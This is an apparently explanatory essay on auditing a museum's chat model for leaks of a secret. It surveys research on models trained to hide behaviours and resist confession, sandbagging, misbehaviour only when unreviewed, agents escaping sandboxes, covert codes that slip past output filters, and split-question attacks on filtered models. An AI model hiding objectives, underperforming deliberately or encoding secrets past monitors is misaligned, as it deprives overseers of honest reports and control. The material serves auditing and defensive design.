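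where α sets the strength. Suppose "copy" has a probability of 3% in the museum's model and 1% in the reference model, and every other token is slightly less likely than in the reference. With α at 3, the probability of "copy" rises to about 47%.

The same formula could hinder the tester after a direct question. Concealment training has made the model more likely than the reference model to refuse such questions, and the formula would exaggerate that tendency. Leaving out the chat format should help, because the training examples were all conversations.

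*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tests two methods on the *AuditBench* models, which resist confessing to a hidden behaviour. One exaggerates differences between next-token distributions, much as above. The other works on the weights. It subtracts each matrix of the reference model from the matching matrix of the tuned one and splits the difference into components:

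$$W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{ref}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The method keeps only the largest component. According to the post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, this can preserve the hidden behaviour while removing the effect of the training against confession. The hidden behaviour and its concealment can therefore sit in separable parts of the weights.

The method greatly improved results on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but did little better than the baseline on models that had learned it from example chats. It would probably not isolate the museum's secret, because one record among thousands is unlikely to cause the largest change in the weights.

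### Training a model to report on itself

The museum's testers could also train the model to answer honestly. For *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the assistant answers a school-level question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The assistant's first answer is false in half of the conversations.

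They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective in the system message, such as getting a user's email address, and an instruction to keep it confidential. Afterwards they asked whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the precision and recall of the confessions:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

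The ordinary GPT-4.1 never confessed, so it scored 0. The retrained model scored 0.98, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of the tests without a hidden objective. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

The training worked only because the model had learned both to produce the false answers and to admit they were false. When the researchers supplied the false answers and trained only the admissions, the later questions recovered no details. The retrained model also followed system instructions less reliably when a user contradicted them (61% of the time, down from 72%). Since the secrecy rule was a system instruction, some of the confessions may reflect weaker obedience, although Li, Phuong and Tan doubt this was the main cause.

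All the objectives were in the context, so the result is most relevant to a museum that puts its catalogue in the system message. Li, Phuong and Tan warn that a model may learn an objective from examples without being able to describe it.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, looked for a secret stored in a model's weights. They used a replica of the hidden-objective model from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The model exploits invented biases in the system that scores its replies during training. The researchers trained an adapter that stays off while the model replies, so training it can't change how the model normally behaves. After the reply, the tester switches the adapter on and tells the model to review its reply honestly and end with a pass or a fail.

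| Reviewer | Exploiting replies flagged | Clean replies passed |
|---|---|---|
| The test model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| The original Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The test model, with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The original Llama never learned the invented biases, so its 46.1% shows how much a reviewer can detect from the replies alone. But it also had no training as a reviewer, so some of the 50-point gap may come from review training rather than hidden knowledge. A better control would be the original Llama with the same review training. The written reviews are stronger evidence of hidden knowledge, because they often named the particular bias, and sometimes the fictional Oxford study it appeared in, and an outside reviewer could not have known about either.

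Half of the replies in this test were exploiting ones. If only one in 100 were, about 17% of the flags would be correct.

The method did badly on invented statistics unless the training covered them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a number without representing it as false, in which case the adapter would have no internal sign of falsehood to report.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter on hundreds of models with known behaviours, so that an auditor could attach it to a new model and ask what that model had learned. On the same kind of hidden-objective model, the adapter brought out 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. The model had picked up one of the 16 through generalisation rather than direct training. It never stated the objective that connected the behaviours.

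*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested this adapter on seven other hidden behaviours. Its rate of correct reports ranged from zero to 100% across these behaviours. Where it failed, it described a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. Training a separate adapter for each model produced some correct reports on all seven, but this requires the model's fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

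A confession from a retrained model is therefore like one from a prefill. The museum should train its original model in the same way, ask it the same questions, and count how often it also produces a confession that the painting is a copy.

### Relearning and the model that never knew

A tester can also train the model on more data and see whether the missing information returns. If the new data doesn't depend on the secret, training on it can't add information about the secret. The museum could train its copy and original models on identical truthful answers about the other rooms, then ask both about Room 4. If their answers differed systematically, the difference would have to come from what was already in their weights.

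Researchers have seen information return in this way after unlearning. *Unlearning or Obfuscating* (2024) describes models that had stopped producing certain keywords but produced them again after more training on related text that never contained those keywords. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), further training on general-knowledge questions about subjects like history and sport raised a measure of one unlearned model's forgotten knowledge from 15% to 58%.

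Training on the forgotten examples themselves brings back more knowledge, as *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports for the invented authors in TOFU. But a model that never had the knowledge can also learn it from those examples, so recovery alone doesn't show that the knowledge was still in the model. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes a model without the knowledge as a control, in tests on image classifiers that had to forget one category. The table shows average accuracy on the forgotten category before and after the same relearning attack. SCRUB is an unlearning method.

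| Image collection | Retrained without the category | Unlearned with SCRUB |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% → 66% | 1% → 24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% → 70% | 1% → 63% |
| TinyImageNet | 0% → 85% | 1% → 77% |

The control models, which had never seen the category, learned it better than the unlearned models did. Without that comparison, a jump from 1% to 77% would have looked like strong evidence of hidden knowledge.

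Slow relearning is also ambiguous. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that some unlearned language models recovered little because the unlearning had damaged them generally. A tester can check for this by teaching both models an unrelated new fact and comparing how quickly they learn it.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used learning speed to test for hidden behaviours. They trained five models to misbehave in different ways, but only when the system message said that nobody would review the replies. Five control models always behaved well. Ten attacks using prefills and other personas couldn't distinguish the misbehaving models from the controls.

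The team then trained every model on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour, without that system message, updating only a random 5% of the weights. The models that already had the behaviour learned to show it everywhere faster than the controls did. When the team trained all the weights, the controls learned it as well and the difference disappeared. When it trained too few, neither group learned anything.

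In a second comparison, the team trained each of the five models on all five behaviours. Four of the models learned their own behaviour most easily. The fifth model's behaviour was leaving tasks unfinished, which none of the models learned well. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the test gives false alarms or misses a behaviour, and the tester must already suspect a behaviour to write examples of it.

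The museum could adapt this design by training separate copies of both models on "the painting is a copy" and on "the painting is the original". If the copy model learns the first statement faster and the original model learns the second faster, general damage can't easily explain the pattern. Training a third model that never saw a record for Room 4 in the same way would show how quickly an uninformed model learns each statement.

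### Whether the test models are too easy

Much of this evidence comes from narrowly fine-tuned models, which may be unusually easy to read. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces left by this training are a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by shifting slightly towards baking on every input. When the researchers removed this constant shift, the models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

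Adding ordinary web text to the training data weakened the traces, clearly so even with only one unrelated text for every ten baking texts. With equal amounts of each, the agents no longer reliably identified even the subject, although some models also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn against treating narrow test models as stand-ins for commercial chat models.

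How a test model learned its behaviour also affects how hard it is to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and that stronger training against confession made audits harder.

Some evidence comes from models that nobody prepared for the test. An earlier search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues updated 5% of the adapter weights, the model's score for false claims about code was 64% of its score with full training. For the other two behaviours, the figure was 0%.

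The museum's model may be closer to the easy cases, because its extra training consisted of catalogue records and refusals. Mixing in unrelated text would probably make the traces harder to read, and developers can also train a model to defeat detectors that read its activations.

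## What complete suppression would require

Even if testing finds no leaks, the system may still leak secrets. If the museum wants a guarantee that nothing leaks, it has to build the system so that leaks are impossible.

### Using a secret gives it away

If a secret improves the model's replies and the observer can see the improvement, the replies depend on the secret. This violates noninterference by definition, so better training can't prevent the violation while keeping the visible improvement.

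Cywiński and colleagues' User Gender model is a clear case. It denies knowing the user's gender, yet its advice on matters such as iron intake depends on that gender. Suppose both genders are equally likely, and an observer reads the answer to a question that has one suitable answer for each gender. The observer guesses the gender that the answer suits. If the advice suits a female user with probability $a_f$ and a male user with probability $a_m$, then

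$$\Pr[\text{the guess is right}] = \frac{a_f + a_m}{2} = \Pr[\text{the advice suits the user}]$$

The guess is right exactly when the advice is suitable, so the two probabilities are equal. Under noninterference both are 50%, and the advice is no better than advice from a model that never learned the user's gender.

The leak grows faster than the benefit as the user asks more questions. If the advice suits the user 60% of the time and the errors are independent, an observer who reads 100 answers can identify the user's gender about 98% of the time, while the advice still suits the user only 60% of the time.

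The developer can respond in three ways. It can stop the model from using the gender, for example by having it give the recommended iron intake for each gender. It can stop keeping the gender secret from the person chatting, who presumably knows it already. Or it can promise secrecy only from people who can't read the replies. The trained denial adds little protection, because anyone who can read it can also ask about iron.

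The museum is in an easier position because its visitors gain almost nothing from a chat model that knows whether the painting is a copy. It can give up using that knowledge in the model. Other developers need their models to use the secret, so they have to choose among remedies with different guarantees.

| Remedy | What it can guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never give the model the secret | Exact noninterference, if nothing else in the training data or context depends on the secret | Every use of the secret, and often some related knowledge |
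| Track labels outside the model | Secret data doesn't reach a forbidden reader by the routes the proof covers | Blocked tasks |
| Randomise the replies | A numerical limit on the leak, which weakens with each reply | Less accurate replies |
| Filter the replies | Nothing against an unknown code, or a numerical limit if the filter also withholds replies at random | Missing replies |

### Never giving the model the secret

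If the training data and the context are the same whether the painting is a copy or the original, the model's weights, activations and replies have the same distribution in both cases. Even someone who downloads the model can't learn the museum's secret from it.

The museum's choice of what to remove must not depend on the secret either. Suppose it removes authenticity records only for copies. A visitor who asks about every room could notice that the model can give the history of every painting except the one in Room 4, and infer that this painting is a copy. The museum therefore has to remove the same kind of record for every work.

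This is easy for the museum because the secret entered its model through a small amount of further training. The museum can go back to the public model and repeat that training without the authenticity records. Removing a whole subject from a model's original training is much harder.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to keep models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put about half of them back. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated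 abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can usually undo safeguards added after the original training within a few hundred steps.

A filter that works on whole documents can miss short passages in otherwise harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases in English documents. They filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

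The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, but they may still have learned some of the subject that the filter was meant to remove. Rathi and Radford found that token labelling errors make filtering less effective, although a stricter threshold can compensate if the developer accepts losing more harmless text. A filter that misses anything can make a leak much smaller without achieving noninterference.

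Developers already filter personal information in this way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sensitive personal details from all the pretraining data, as well as near-duplicate texts, which a model would be more likely to memorise.

Even if a filter removes every explicit mention of a fact, a model can sometimes infer it from other facts. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3.5 on distances between an unnamed "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 km away. No training example identified the city, but the trained model could say that it was Paris and answer questions about its country and food.

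The model needed about 5,000 examples for each unnamed city, and this kind of inference was unreliable for more complicated facts. But whether a painting is a copy is a much simpler fact than a city's location. An insurance value of £2,000 for a famous painting would reveal that it is a copy, so the museum would have to remove that value too.

If the staff need a model that can answer truthfully, the museum can run the same filtered weights in two separate contexts and put the catalogue only in the staff's context. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the removed knowledge when somebody supplied it in the context. The staff's model would rely on this ability, although it was a weakness for O'Brien and colleagues' purpose.

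The separation has to be complete. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, running in separate sandboxes, communicated through a shared service for downloading software packages before breaking into Hugging Face's systems. A memory feature or search index shared by the museum's two chats could connect them in the same way.

### Tracking labels outside the model

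Some systems have to handle secret and public information together. For example, the museum might use an AI agent, a model that can call software tools, to read its files and send emails to visitors. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that training the agent never to reveal a secret gives only a statistical guarantee. How often the agent keeps the secret depends on the inputs it receives.

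Ordinary software around the model can enforce a rule more reliably. In information-flow control, the software labels each piece of data with the people who may read it. When it combines two pieces, the result keeps the restrictions of both. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text made from both.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system of this kind called FIDES. Before the agent calls a tool, FIDES checks the labels on the call against a policy. For example, it blocks a call that would send an email to someone who isn't allowed to read the contents.

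Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. If two sets of files differ only in their secrets, and the agent carries out the same sequence of steps on both, the public data in the two sets will still match afterwards.

The property doesn't restrict which steps the agent chooses. For example, an agent could read the catalogue and order extra guards for Room 4 only if the painting is the original. Anyone who sees the order then learns the secret without receiving any secret text. The proof also treats the model as deterministic and leaves out timing and packet sizes.

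The team deliberately chose this weaker property. They say that under noninterference, the agent essentially could not use any tool that might change public data after using one that might read secret data.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, prove something closer to noninterference. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value and conversation carries a label. Their theorem covers every program in the basic language, including code the model writes during a run, and holds however the model behaves. They checked the proof by computer. They say FIDES also has a noninterference theorem, but Costa and colleagues claim only explicit secrecy for it.

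The property that LLMbda satisfies is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. It allows the secret to affect whether a program finishes, which matters because LLMbda enforces its rules by stopping programs that would break them. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities of a visible result q under two different secrets. A run that doesn't finish has no result, so each set of probabilities may add up to less than one. The theorem guarantees that there is a third set of probabilities ω, also adding up to at most one, with

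$$\mu(q) \le \omega(q) \quad \text{and} \quad \nu(q) \le \omega(q)$$

for every q. This means that μ and ν could become identical if the program finished more often. If it always finishes under both secrets, they are already identical, and the program satisfies noninterference exactly. Otherwise, the difference between them has a limit:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu(q) - \nu(q)| \le \frac{d_\mu + d_\nu}{2}$$

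Here $d_\mu$ and $d_\nu$ are the probabilities that the program doesn't finish. If it fails to finish 2% of the time under one secret and 6% under the other, the left-hand side is at most 0.04.

The theorem's exception for unfinished runs can be large enough to reveal whether the painting is the original. An agent that always replies when the painting is the original and always stops before replying when it is a copy satisfies the theorem, but anyone who notices the missing reply can tell that the painting is a copy.

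A longer secret can leak through repeated runs. Garby and colleagues describe this problem in CaMeL, an earlier system that tracked labels inside each run but not in the loop that restarted failed runs. An attacker could trigger repeated runs and observe which ones failed, extracting the whole secret one bit at a time.

Neither proof covers a secret in the weights. Both compare runs of the same model on different data, whereas the museum's copy model and original model are different models. Label tracking can protect a catalogue in a file or a system message, but not a record that the model has already learned.

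The practical tests also measured a different threat. Both teams used AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether instructions hidden in documents can take control of an agent. On its 16 banking tasks, run three times each, an LLMbda agent using GPT-5.2 succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policy checks on. Across three models, the LLMbda agent resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. These results suggest that an agent can remain useful under strict label tracking, although the LLMbda agent enforced only some of CaMeL's policies. The tests didn't measure how much a curious reader could learn from the agent's replies.

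### Why labels spread

In ordinary software, a tool can follow data through the code to find which inputs affect a result. A language model computes each token from its whole context, and its code doesn't show which parts affected the result. The safe rule is to give the model's output every label on its input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this the only assumption currently available. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that applies the rule even to an isolated model that can't call tools.

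The result is label creep, in which more and more data gets the strictest label. Suppose the museum's agent has a memory and makes 20 tool calls in random order, of which 4 read secret files. Everything it does after reading the first secret file also gets the secret label. On average, 84% of the calls get that label, including some that only look up the café's opening hours.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated ways to slow this down by dividing the work among several agents. Each task had 20 tool calls, some of which needed results from others. With 5 agents and 4 secret calls, passing all messages through a central coordinator raised the share of calls with the secret label by about 5 percentage points over letting the agents communicate directly.

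Using more agents reduced the spread, as did giving all the secret calls to a few of them. But more agents can mean many more connections to monitor. Five agents that can all communicate directly have 10 connections, and 20 agents have 190. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't prevent the spread and that these systems also need declassification. Their simulation didn't include a language model, and it counted every call with a secret label as a loss, although a real policy might allow some of those calls.

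Another approach is to remove labels from inputs that the model didn't use. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate which inputs the model used by examining its attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. They tested prompts from more than 2,000 groups of related open-source projects and found that 12% to 14% of the inputs didn't reach the output. Even a perfect method could therefore remove labels from only about one input in eight.

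Sightline found 44% to 66% of unused inputs when the team set it to miss about 1% of the used ones. In an agent, it removed about half the unnecessary labels. Xu and colleagues prove that weak attention can't certify that an input had no effect, so the method can offer only a statistical guarantee. The guarantee holds on average for calls like those used to set the threshold, but an attacker can choose calls that are unlike them.

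Sightline also counts an input as used only if the output visibly reflects it. By that standard, a PIN that slightly changes a list of random numbers would probably count as unused.

FIDES can declassify answers that have few possible values. A separate model reads the secret file and may answer only yes or no, so its answer carries at most one bit. Garby and colleagues use the same reasoning when an agent has to trust a value taken from an untrusted email. If the value must be one of n fixed options, whoever wrote the email controls at most log₂ n bits. Limiting an answer to one bit doesn't protect the painting's status, because the status is only one bit.

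### Making replies nearly independent of the secret

A developer who knows all the possible values of a secret can try to make the replies look the same for each one. In the café example, software could shorten one in six of the copy model's long replies. This would lower its rate of long replies from 60% to the original model's 50%, so an observer could learn nothing from the length.

This calibration covers only the feature the museum measured, and the shortened replies might differ in other ways. It is also practical only for a small set of values. A developer concealing a four-digit PIN would have to measure and correct 10,000 rates.

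If the secret is in the context, software can protect every feature of the reply by sometimes giving the model a false catalogue. Suppose the software supplies the true catalogue with probability 0.55 before each reply, and otherwise supplies one with "copy" and "original" swapped. No reply can then be more than 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, times as likely under one secret as under the other. This is differential privacy with δ = 0 and ε = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

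The limit holds for any model and any question, because it depends only on the random choice of catalogue. It also covers timing, as long as nothing else in the system depends on the true catalogue.

The limit weakens with repetition. If the software makes a new random choice for each of k replies, the ratio can reach $e^{k\varepsilon}$. A visitor who starts out undecided then guesses correctly with probability at most

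$$\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{k\varepsilon}}$$

This formula allows for every reply pointing to the same answer. Usually some replies will point to "copy" and others to "original", so the visitor does less well. The last column of the table assumes that each reply makes it obvious which catalogue the model saw.

| Replies | Upper limit from the formula | Visitor's actual chance |
|---|---|---|
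| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 88% | 62% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 84% |
| 270 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Under the museum's claim, a visitor with 100 messages has at most a 60% chance of guessing right. To meet that limit in this way, the software could use the true catalogue only about 51.3% of the time. Answers that depend on the painting's status would then be barely more accurate than a coin toss.

The software could instead choose a catalogue once for each visitor and keep using it. If it had a 60% chance of choosing the true one, a visitor could ask any number of questions and still have only a 60% chance of guessing right. But five visitors could raise that chance to 68% by comparing their answers, and 40% of visitors would be talking to a model with false information.

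### Filtering what the model writes

Many services have software that reads each reply and blocks it if it contains something forbidden. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that a filter can't reliably do this by judging what a reply means. Their proof makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
- A forbidden message is still forbidden in code if the user can decode it.
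- The filter doesn't know which codes the user knows.

Suppose a filter allows some replies and forbids others. There is always a code that turns a forbidden reply into an allowed one, so any allowed reply might be an encoded forbidden message. To suppress forbidden messages completely, the filter would have to forbid that reply too. The only consistent filters therefore allow everything or forbid everything.

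For example, a visitor could tell the museum's model to end its reply with "Enjoy your visit" if the painting is a copy and "Enjoy your day" if it isn't. A filter that reads only the reply can't distinguish either ending from ordinary politeness.

The proof shows that a filter can't rule out every code, but it doesn't show that attacks using codes usually work. The model has to follow the request to use the code, and concealment training may make it refuse. It also has to apply the code correctly, and the paper notes that models often make mistakes in arithmetic, although a tool for running programs would help.

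A filter that also reads the visitor's message could block an obvious request like the one about endings. It can't catch every request, because a visitor can describe a code as a computer program. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour is of a forbidden kind. Strictly, the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but the paper cites computer viruses as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice.

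The paper mentions one exception, letting the model choose only from a list of replies approved in advance. This makes the model much less useful, and its choice of reply can still carry information. A list of just the two polite endings would be enough to leak the museum's secret.

Filters can also fail when an observer combines several individually harmless replies. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) had one model split forbidden multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry into innocent-looking parts, put these to a second model protected by a filter, and use the replies to answer the original questions. With Llama 8B as the attacker, this extracted about twice as much information about the biology questions as a standard method for getting round refusals (0.59 against 0.28 on the paper's measure), and it triggered the filter less often.

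The team proposes limiting how much each reply is expected to leak. Their measure counts only increases in the observer's belief in forbidden answers. If the museum treats both "copy" and "original" as forbidden, the measure is the same as mutual information. With a limit of ε for each reply, the total leak from k questions in separate conversations satisfies

$$\text{total leak} \le k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j$$

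where $D_j$ measures how strongly reply j depends on the earlier replies, given what the observer believed at the start. If there is no such dependence, the limit is simply kε. The extra terms matter when replies fit together. "The museum displays 12 copies" and "There are 11 copies outside Room 4" may each reveal little about the painting, but together they show that it is a copy.

To enforce the limit for each reply, software can pass on the model's reply with probability t and otherwise return a blank:

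$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{I_{\max}},\, 1\right)$$

Here $I_{\max}$ is the expected leak from the most revealing question anyone could ask. Suppose the museum accepts a total leak of 0.1 bits over 100 questions, so ε is 0.001 bits per question. If no question leaked more than the 0.007 bits that the length of a café reply leaks, visitors would get an answer to about one question in seven. If some question could reveal the whole secret, $I_{\max}$ would be one bit and visitors would get an answer to one question in a thousand, even when they asked about the café.

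The museum doesn't know $I_{\max}$. Its best attack gives only a lower bound, and if the true value is higher, the software will answer too often and break the limit.

Glukhov, Han and their co-authors also prove that any method that meets the limit reduces what honest users can learn. A user can learn at most ε plus an allowance, which is larger if their question has little to do with the forbidden one. The allowance is zero when the model's usefulness depends on the secret itself, as with advice tailored to gender, and every answer about the secret is forbidden. The user can then learn at most ε about the secret from each reply.

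### What a limited observer allows

A developer often needs to protect a secret only from certain people, for a certain time and against a certain number of questions. If reply length were the only leak, the museum's claim about visitors who send up to 100 messages would still hold if its two models' rates of long replies differed by about 2.5 percentage points. With a limit of 10 messages, the rates could differ by about 8 points.

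A message limit is much cheaper than retraining a model, but it works only if visitors can't easily get around it. Someone who opens 10 accounts with 10 messages each has 100 messages again.

Changing the secret also stops leaks from building up. Bhardwaj and colleagues' attack on PINs relied on collecting many replies, so a system that changed its PIN after every few replies would give an attacker far fewer replies about each PIN. The museum can't change whether its painting is a copy, but if it plans to announce the truth next spring, the protection only has to last until then.

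An ordinary filter is useful too, since most visitors who ask about the painting won't try to invent a code. It is much weaker against a determined attacker. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a safeguard works 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%.

A small leak may be acceptable to developers whose systems have to use a secret. An agent that enters a customer's PIN on a payment page, for example, needs the PIN. But the museum's visitor chat works just as well without the authenticity records, so the museum has no reason to accept even a small leak.

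## What a complete audit would require

If the museum keeps its current model, it has to rely on an audit, because the way it built the system doesn't guarantee that nothing leaks. One good experiment can establish that a leak exists. If a set of tests finds no leak, the auditor can make a quantified claim about those tests, but testing alone can't establish that there is no leak.

### Showing that a leak exists

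An auditor can report a leak after finding just one observation whose distribution depends on the secret, without listing every channel or explaining how the information gets out. But the audit needs controls, because models that aren't hiding anything can also produce convincing evidence.

Shenoy and colleagues met this problem with their introspection adapter, which makes a model describe its own learned behaviour. They applied it to two models trained to underperform on purpose in capability tests, which ten detection methods had failed to identify reliably in an earlier auditing game. With the adapter attached, the two models described some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their responses. But models that had other hidden behaviours and didn't underperform on purpose gave the same kind of description 15.8% of the time. If one model in ten underperforms on purpose, an auditor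 who trusts a single such description will be right only about 19% of the time.

Running many tests also makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the museum runs one test for each of the twelve rows of the channel table, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and nothing leaks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. Lowering each test's false-alarm rate to about 0.4% keeps that chance below 5%.

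### What a clean result rules out

Suppose each reply from the museum's model reveals the secret with probability p. The chance that n independent replies all stay clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. If 3,000 replies contain no leak, the museum can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 0.1%. A model just under that limit could still leak the secret nearly 1,000 times in a million replies.

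Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked as well as how many patients they studied. Likewise, if the software that checks the museum's replies detects only half of all leaks, the limit doubles to 0.2%. An auditor can estimate the share it detects by adding some replies known to leak information and counting how many the software finds.

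The museum should also decide beforehand what leak rate it would accept. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a negative claim as a statistical test against a threshold chosen in advance. With a threshold of 0.1%, the museum needs 2,995 replies if it allows no leaks, or about 4,740 if it allows one. It can't start with the smaller sample and extend it after seeing a leak, unless it uses a sequential test designed for that. A model that leaks at half the threshold rate still has a 78% chance of failing the zero-leak test.

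These numbers apply only to the mix of prompts the auditor sampled from, and they assume that each reply comes from a new, randomly chosen prompt. An auditor could also collect 3,000 replies by asking 30 questions 100 times each. If none leaked, up to about 9.5% of questions of that kind could still produce a leak every time, because the auditor tried only 30 of them.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies models that misbehave only on inputs that are rare in testing but common in use. One example is a self-driving car that somebody tests with very little snow and then sells to a driver in a snowy region. If a fraction ε of test prompts would trigger the behaviour, the number of random prompts m that a tester needs to have a chance of at least 1 − η of hitting one is

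$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the museum's model keeps the secret in English but always reveals it in Dutch, and one test prompt in 10,000 is in Dutch. The auditor would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one in Dutch. With 3,000 prompts, the auditor has a 74% chance of including none. If an exhibition later raises the share of Dutch messages to one in ten, the leak rate will be 10%, a hundred times the limit the museum calculated.

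Better statistics can't solve this. With δ for the share of triggering prompts in real use, Srivastava proves that any estimate of the real leak rate must, in the worst case, have an average error of at least

$$\frac{\delta}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

if the model always leaks on those prompts and never on others. In the Dutch example, this is about 1.9 percentage points. The proof considers two models that behave identically except on triggering prompts, so a tester who hasn't hit one can't tell which model they have. Choosing each prompt in the light of earlier replies doesn't help if the triggers have no pattern, because every new prompt has the same small chance of hitting one. Of course, an auditor who thinks of testing in Dutch will find this leak with a single message.

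Some researchers have worked on a related problem, which is that a model answers far more questions in use than anyone can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) both describe estimating how likely each test question is to produce a bad reply, then projecting the risk for a larger number of questions. If F(τ) is the share of questions whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new questions has a higher risk is

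$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if one question in 10,000 has more than a 1% chance of revealing the secret, 10,000 new questions have a 63% chance of including at least one like it. This estimate is more informative than an average leak rate because an attacker can sometimes get the secret by repeating one very revealing question. But the calculation only holds if future questions resemble the test questions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* doesn't cover changes in the kind of question, and its discussion of limitations mentions attackers who adjust their questions to the model's replies.

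### Why tests can't show that no leak exists

To show that no leak exists, an audit would have to cover every input and every channel. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token messages, and the model could leak on any of them. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), auditors without inside access have to choose what to try by rules of thumb because there are so many possible inputs. Any channel that nobody thought to list also goes untested.

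Access to the weights lets an auditor run more tests but doesn't guarantee success. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient auditor can find certain hidden behaviours in a class of feedforward networks, even with the weights. Their proof doesn't cover language models in general.

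A claim that nothing leaks must therefore be based on how the museum built the system, which an auditor can check by examining the training data and the software around the model.

### How often an auditor finds what is there

An audit that finds no leak is weak evidence that none exists if the auditor would probably have missed one. Testing the auditor on models with known secrets, which is the purpose of *AuditBench*, can show how likely it is to miss a leak.

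The benchmark has 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either 6,000 conversations, half of which displayed the behaviour, or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning or KTO. With four training combinations for each of the 14 behaviours, there are 56 models.

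The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under test and write system messages, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten predictions of the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged any of the ten right. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 set-ups. The table gives some of the averages.

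| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefills, the user's turn or plain text, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
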